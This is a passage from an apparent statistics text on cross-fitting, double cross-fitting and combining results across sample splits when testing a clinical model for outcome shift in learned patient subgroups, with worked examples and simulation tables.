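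The same overlap requirement still applies. Every kind of case in the target must also appear in the source, but the source may contain kinds of case that the target lacks.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians used sample splitting for this purpose long before machine learning made it popular. Kennedy traces it to work by Hasminskii and Ibragimov in 1978 and suggests that it was initially attractive because it simplified proofs. In 1982, Peter Bickel estimated nuisance functions from a small fraction of the sample, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, Anton Schick extended these results in 1986 to a split into two equal halves. In 1988, Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov used splitting to estimate averages of squared density derivatives, where the unknown density is the nuisance function.

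Economists had a more practical motive for splitting samples. With many weak instruments, a regression that predicts the treatment from them overfits, and its predictions bias the estimated effect. The earlier simulation with 200 instruments has the same kind of bias. In 1995, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger proposed split-sample instrumental variables, which fits the regression on one half of the sample and uses it to predict the treatment in the other half.

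In 2011, Wenjing Zheng and Mark van der Laan combined splitting with TMLE, the method that adjusts an outcome model before plugging it in. Chernozhukov and colleagues then combined splitting with Neyman-orthogonal scores in their paper on double machine learning, published in final form in 2018. They took the term "cross-fitting" partly from a 2012 paper by Jianqing Fan and colleagues on estimating the noise level in regressions with many variables. Splitting and orthogonal scores already existed, but the 2018 paper provided a general method for using them with almost any learner, provided it predicts accurately enough.

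### Double cross-fitting

In ordinary cross-fitting, the analyst fits Ẑ0 and π̂ on the same cases, so their errors may be correlated. This affects E0[(π̂ − π)(Z0 − Ẑ0)], the bias that remains in the one-step estimate of E1[Z0]. For any feature values x, the error in each function is the sum of its bias and a random part that depends on which cases were in the fitting data. If the analyst fits the functions on separate cases, the random parts are independent, and the expected product of the errors is the product of the two biases. If the functions share cases, the random parts may be correlated, which can add to the expected product.

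Double cross-fitting removes this addition. Zivich and Breskin, following Whitney Newey and James Robins, divide the data into three parts. They fit the outcome model on one part and the propensity model on another, compute the estimate on the third, and then rotate the roles. The method is particularly useful with undersmoothed models, because undersmoothing reduces bias but increases random error. With suitable undersmoothing, double cross-fitting achieves the fastest known rate of convergence.

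Zivich and Breskin tested cross-fitting on 2,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 people, in which a statin reduced the risk of heart disease. They fitted the nuisance functions with a weighted combination of several learners, including a random forest and a neural network.

| Method, with machine learning | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| AIPW, no splitting | 91.3% | 0.066 |
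| TMLE, no splitting | 89.5% | 0.065 |
| AIPW, double cross-fitting | 95.6% | 0.082 |
| TMLE, double cross-fitting | 95.2% | 0.079 |

These results favour splitting, but they don't show that double cross-fitting is better than ordinary cross-fitting, which Zivich and Breskin did not include. Double cross-fitting also barely reduced the error from poor models. When the regressions omitted nonlinear relationships and interactions present in the simulated data, AIPW had an average error of −0.016 without splitting and −0.015 with double cross-fitting. Coverage rose from 84% to 92%, but probably only because the intervals were wider.

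The drawback is that each function is fitted to less data. Zivich and Breskin chose a sample size of 3,000 so that each third would be large enough to fit the correct models, and suggest that ordinary cross-fitting may be preferable in smaller samples. In the running example, a third of the target is 133 cases, and the standard error of π for complex cases would be 0.23, compared with 0.15 for ordinary cross-fitting with five folds.

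A test of outcome shift can avoid most of this loss of precision, because Ẑ0 does not use the target cases. In each of five rounds, the analyst could fit Ẑ0 on 4,000 of the 8,000 available source cases, and π̂ on the other 4,000 together with all 320 target cases. Ẑ0 and π̂ would then share no data, and the standard error of π would be only 0.16. The benefit would be small with two kinds of case, where the remaining error is already tiny, but could be worthwhile with 27 features and flexible learners.

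The opposite response to a small sample is not to split at all. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern's result on stable learners, described earlier, sometimes justifies this. Leaving out the split made little difference to Karim's estimates of weight gain after giving up smoking. But for deaths among critically ill patients, AIPW and TMLE could give different answers when the functions were fitted on the same cases used for the estimate. The two methods should agree in large samples, so a difference between them is a warning that reusing the cases may be causing harm.

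### When each fold tests a different subgroup

The match with standard causal methods ends when the analyst also learns the subgroup from the data. When the analyst fits only nuisance functions, all five folds estimate the same quantity, E1[Z1 − Z0] = 0.05, even though their versions of Ẑ0 and π̂ differ slightly. In the first stage of SHIFT, the fitting data also determine the detector, and therefore the quantity being tested. Five folds give five detectors, which may mark five different subgroups.

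Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and four of the five detectors mark the complex cases, whose true excess over the tolerance is 0.05. The fifth, misled by its fitting data, marks the routine cases, whose excess is −0.05. The average of the five true excesses is 0.03. The average can be positive only if at least one excess is positive, so evidence of a positive average is evidence that at least one subgroup has been harmed beyond the tolerance. But the hospital can't tell from the average which subgroup that is, and 0.03 is not the excess for either subgroup tested.

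Using all the target cases makes the test more powerful. If all five detectors mark the complex cases, the p-value with a tolerance of 0.05 is about 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the single split. With a tolerance of zero, it is 0.003, compared with 0.025. A hospital that only wants to know whether there is a problem may prefer this version, but acting on a particular subgroup requires identifying one.

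The analyst could test the five subgroups separately and multiply each p-value by five to correct for multiple testing. But each fold contains only about 40 complex target cases, so even with a tolerance of zero, a typical p-value would be 0.11 before the correction and 0.54 after it. The analyst could instead fit a new detector on all 400 target cases. That gives one rule but leaves no cases to test it on, so the hospital would have to wait for new patients.

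Comparing the five detectors can at least show whether the subgroup is stable. Any two share 240 of their 320 target fitting cases, so some agreement is inevitable. If they still mark very different patients, the hospital should not treat any one detector as a description of who is at risk.

### False alarms from learned subgroups

Averaging over folds also weakens the guarantee against false alarms. In a single split, the detector is fixed before the analyst looks at the test cases, but in cross-fitting, the test cases in one fold help to choose the subgroup for the other folds. With nuisance functions, this influence fades as the functions approach the truth. With a detector, it may not fade, because there may be no true target for the detector to approach.

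An analyst again has 20 separate subgroups in which performance has not changed, but now with enough cases for the normal approximation to hold. The analyst divides the data in half, finds the worst subgroup in each half and tests it on the other half. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The analyst then averages the two results and computes the standard error as if they were independent.

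There is a 1 in 20 chance that the same subgroup is the worst in both halves. It then looks bad in both tests, and the average almost always leads to a false alarm. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate is about 2%, because neither test involves the subgroup that looks worst in its half. Overall, the test rejects about 7% of the time instead of 5%. The standard error is calculated as if the two results were uncorrelated, but their correlation is about 0.18.

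The excess is modest, and a tolerance above zero would usually cover it if outcomes had not shifted at all. But its size depends on how the detector works, and the analyst cannot easily calculate it for a flexible detector.

### Fava's central limit theorem

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) studies averages over splits in which each split has its own target. In the typical problem, an analyst uses the same data to train a model and estimate its performance. Under cross-fitting, the target is the average performance of the K models the analyst trained, so it depends on the data.

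Fava proves that the error of such an estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires only that the models converge to some limit as the data grow. They can be arbitrarily complex and converge however slowly, and the limit need not be the truth. The theorem covers cross-fitting, repeated cross-fitting and repeated random splits, and it also applies to the difference in a model's performance between two groups.

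The variance depends on the way the analyst splits the data. Cross-fitting gives the same variance as testing on the entire dataset. If the analyst instead draws M independent splits and tests on a share s of the data each time, the variance is larger by the factor

(1/s + M − 1)/M

The factor is 2 for a single even split and 1.1 for ten, and it approaches 1 as M grows. It therefore takes many rounds of repeated random splitting to match the precision of one round of cross-fitting.

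These weak conditions do not replace the product-of-errors condition for outcome shift, because Fava's theorem concerns the target defined by the fitted functions, which may differ from E1[Z1 − Z0]. In the earlier example, where Ẑ0 was 0.26 instead of 0.30 for complex cases, the plug-in estimate was centred on 0.07. The theorem would justify an interval for 0.07, although the true difference is 0.05. With the one-step correction and a density ratio of 2.25, the interval would be centred on 0.052. The analyst still needs both the correction and accurate functions to centre the interval on 0.05.

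For a learned subgroup, by contrast, the analyst wants a target that depends on the data. But the detector may not meet the theorem's conditions. With the 20 identical subgroups, the choice of the worst one never converges. If the tolerance is above zero and outcomes have not shifted, the detector should eventually mark nobody. It then converges, but the average excess over all cases has zero variance in the limit. Fava gives an example of the same form, an average of outcomes multiplied by a fitted function that approaches zero, and warns that the usual interval may then contain its target too rarely. So the normal approximation is least reliable when no subgroup has been harmed, which is when the analyst needs it to prevent false alarms.

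### Comparing two models

A similar problem arises when a hospital tests whether a retrained model is better than a simple baseline. Suppose the baseline predicts the average risk for every patient and the recorded features do not help predict the outcome. As the training data grows, the retrained model's predictions also approach the average risk. The two models then make almost the same errors on the same patients, so the sampling noise in their losses cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The remaining noise is smaller and comes from fitting the model. The usual standard error does not account for it, so the interval for the difference can be too narrow.

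Fava's remedy uses the fact that the noise does not cancel within a single fold, where the analyst estimates the retrained model's loss from the held-out cases alone but the baseline's loss from the entire dataset. Fava uses the estimated correlations between the fold-by-fold differences to combine them into a test of whether any trained model beats the baseline. If this test rejects, the analyst reports the usual interval; otherwise, the analyst extends it to include zero.

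The resulting interval is reliable when the trained models are no better than the baseline or clearly better, but it may overstate the advantage of a model that is only slightly better. Fava's more cautious version keeps the extended interval unless a trained model beats the baseline by more than a chosen margin.

One of Fava's applications uses about as little data as a small hospital would have. The dataset contains 319 households in Accra, Ghana, of which 22 were below the poverty line 13 years after the first survey. Fava trained random forests to predict poverty from the first survey and compared the third of households with the highest predicted risk to the third with the lowest. All the methods in the table combined results over a very large number of splits.

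| Method | Difference in poverty rate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-fitting | 0.076 | 0.002 to 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Twice the median p-value | 0.083 | −0.052 to 0.208 | 0.228 |
| Sequential testing | not reported | not reported | 0.150 |

Only repeated cross-fitting found a significant difference. The other methods are conservative because they allow for every possible form of dependence between splits. But repeated cross-fitting relies on a normal approximation, and 22 poor households is a small sample for that. In Fava's simulations with no relation between the features and poverty, none of the methods produced many false positives when testing whether the forest beat the average.

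### How much the random split matters

Splitting makes the result depend on how the cases are randomly divided, so two analysts with the same data and method can get different answers.

The effect can be large. In the running example, with a single even split, a tolerance of zero and the error rates in the full data exactly as given, estimates from different random splits have a standard deviation of 0.021 around 0.05. The p-value lies between 0.002 and 0.31 in 90% of splits. About half of splits lead to a rejection at the 5% level, so two analysts using different random splits would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

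Cross-fitting reduces this variation because every case is tested once under any split, so only the fitted functions change. But estimates can still vary noticeably with flexible learners. In one of Zivich and Breskin's simulated datasets of 3,000 people, 100 different splits gave double cross-fitted AIPW estimates between −0.15 and −0.08. Karim's six estimates from the smoking data typically spanned 0.15 kg with one random split and 0.07 kg with repeated splits, for an effect of about 3.3 kg.

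An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most convincing one will get too many false positives. To avoid this, the analyst can decide in advance to repeat the procedure many times and combine all the results. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest combining the estimates by taking their mean or, preferably, their median, which a few extreme splits barely affect. To get the variance, they take each repetition's variance, add the squared difference between its estimate and the median estimate, and take the median of these sums.

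This formula tends to be conservative because it adds the variation of a single split, and the reported median varies less than that. Karim and Fu found that repetition made some intervals conservative. The formula is also meant for cross-fitted estimates. With repeated even splits in the running example, it would give a standard error of about 0.033, but the true standard error of the average over many such splits is 0.021.

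### Combining p-values and e-values

P-values from different splits of the same data are dependent. Their average is not itself a valid p-value, but twice their average is, whatever the form of dependence.

For a test at level α, let the score of a p-value p be 2 − 2p/α if p is below α, and zero otherwise. The score is a convex function of p, so the average score is at least as large as the score of the average p-value. If the average p-value is α/2 or less, its score is at least 1, and so is the average score. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its expected score is α, the area of a triangle with base α and height 2. The average score therefore also has expected value α, and because it is never negative, it reaches 1 with probability at most α. Hence twice the average p-value is at or below α with probability at most α.

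Doubling the median p-value is also valid under any dependence among the p-values. Either method can make the test of learned subgroups valid, though with less power, because each fold's p-value is valid on its own even when the folds influence one another.

Vovk, whose note reproduced Cox's calculation, uses e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null is at most 1. By the argument at the end of the previous proof, it then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so rejecting at 20 or more gives a 5% test. The average of several e-values also has an expected value of at most 1, however they depend on one another, so it doesn't need to be doubled. For a test statistic z that is standard normal under the null, one e-value is exp(λz − λ²/2), where the analyst chooses λ in advance.

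The table shows the results of these methods on many even splits of the running example, with a tolerance of zero and λ = 1.67, a typical value of z here.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One even split, median over splits | p = 0.047 |
| Twice the average p-value | p = 0.17 |
| Twice the median p-value | p = 0.09 |
| Average e-value | 8, equivalent to p = 0.12 |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | p = 0.009 |

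Cross-fitting is the best choice for the average outcome shift, because all folds estimate the same quantity and its standard error properly accounts for the data. The combined p-values and e-values are more useful for learned subgroups, where that standard error can be wrong.

Richard Guo and Rajen Shah's rank-transformed subsampling is meant to avoid the loss of power by estimating the dependence between splits. The analyst draws many random subsamples of the data and repeats the analysis with several splits on each. The analyst then ranks all the resulting test statistics together and replaces them with values from the distribution that a single split's statistic has under the null, such as the standard normal. Averaging these values within each subsample shows how much an average over splits varies when the null is true, and the analyst compares the average from the full data with that.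 Any real harm is also present in the subsamples, so without the ranking step their averages would be high too, and the average from the full data would not stand out.

The method takes a lot of computing because the analyst has to refit every model for every split of every subsample. The subsamples must also be much smaller than the full dataset. This is awkward with 400 target cases, because a detector trained on part of a small subsample may behave quite differently from one trained on 200 or 320 cases.

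### When to stop repeating

More repetitions make the result more reproducible, but they add no patients. In the running example, the standard error stays at about 0.021 no matter how many times the analyst repeats five-fold cross-fitting.

David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano provide a rule for deciding when to stop adding splits. The analyst chooses a limit on the difference between two analysts' averages and how often the difference may exceed it. The procedure then adds splits until the variation among their estimates suggests that the average meets this standard. For example, suppose two analysts of the running example should differ by more than 0.005 only 5% of the time. Single even splits give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.021, so each analyst would need about 2 × (1.96 × 0.021/0.005)² ≈ 140 splits, though far fewer with cross-fitting.

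If the p-value is close to 0.05, different random splits can change the conclusion even when the averages are stable. Fava therefore measures the reproducibility of the p-value itself. The analyst uses the variation among the repetitions already done to calculate a margin, chosen so that another analyst's p-value has only a small, specified probability of being higher by more than that amount. If the p-value is 0.03 and the 5% margin is 0.01, another analyst with the same data would get more than 0.04 at most about 5% of the time. If the margin is 0.04, the finding could easily disappear with different splits, and the analyst should run more repetitions before reporting it. Fava suggests at least one repetition for every ten cases.
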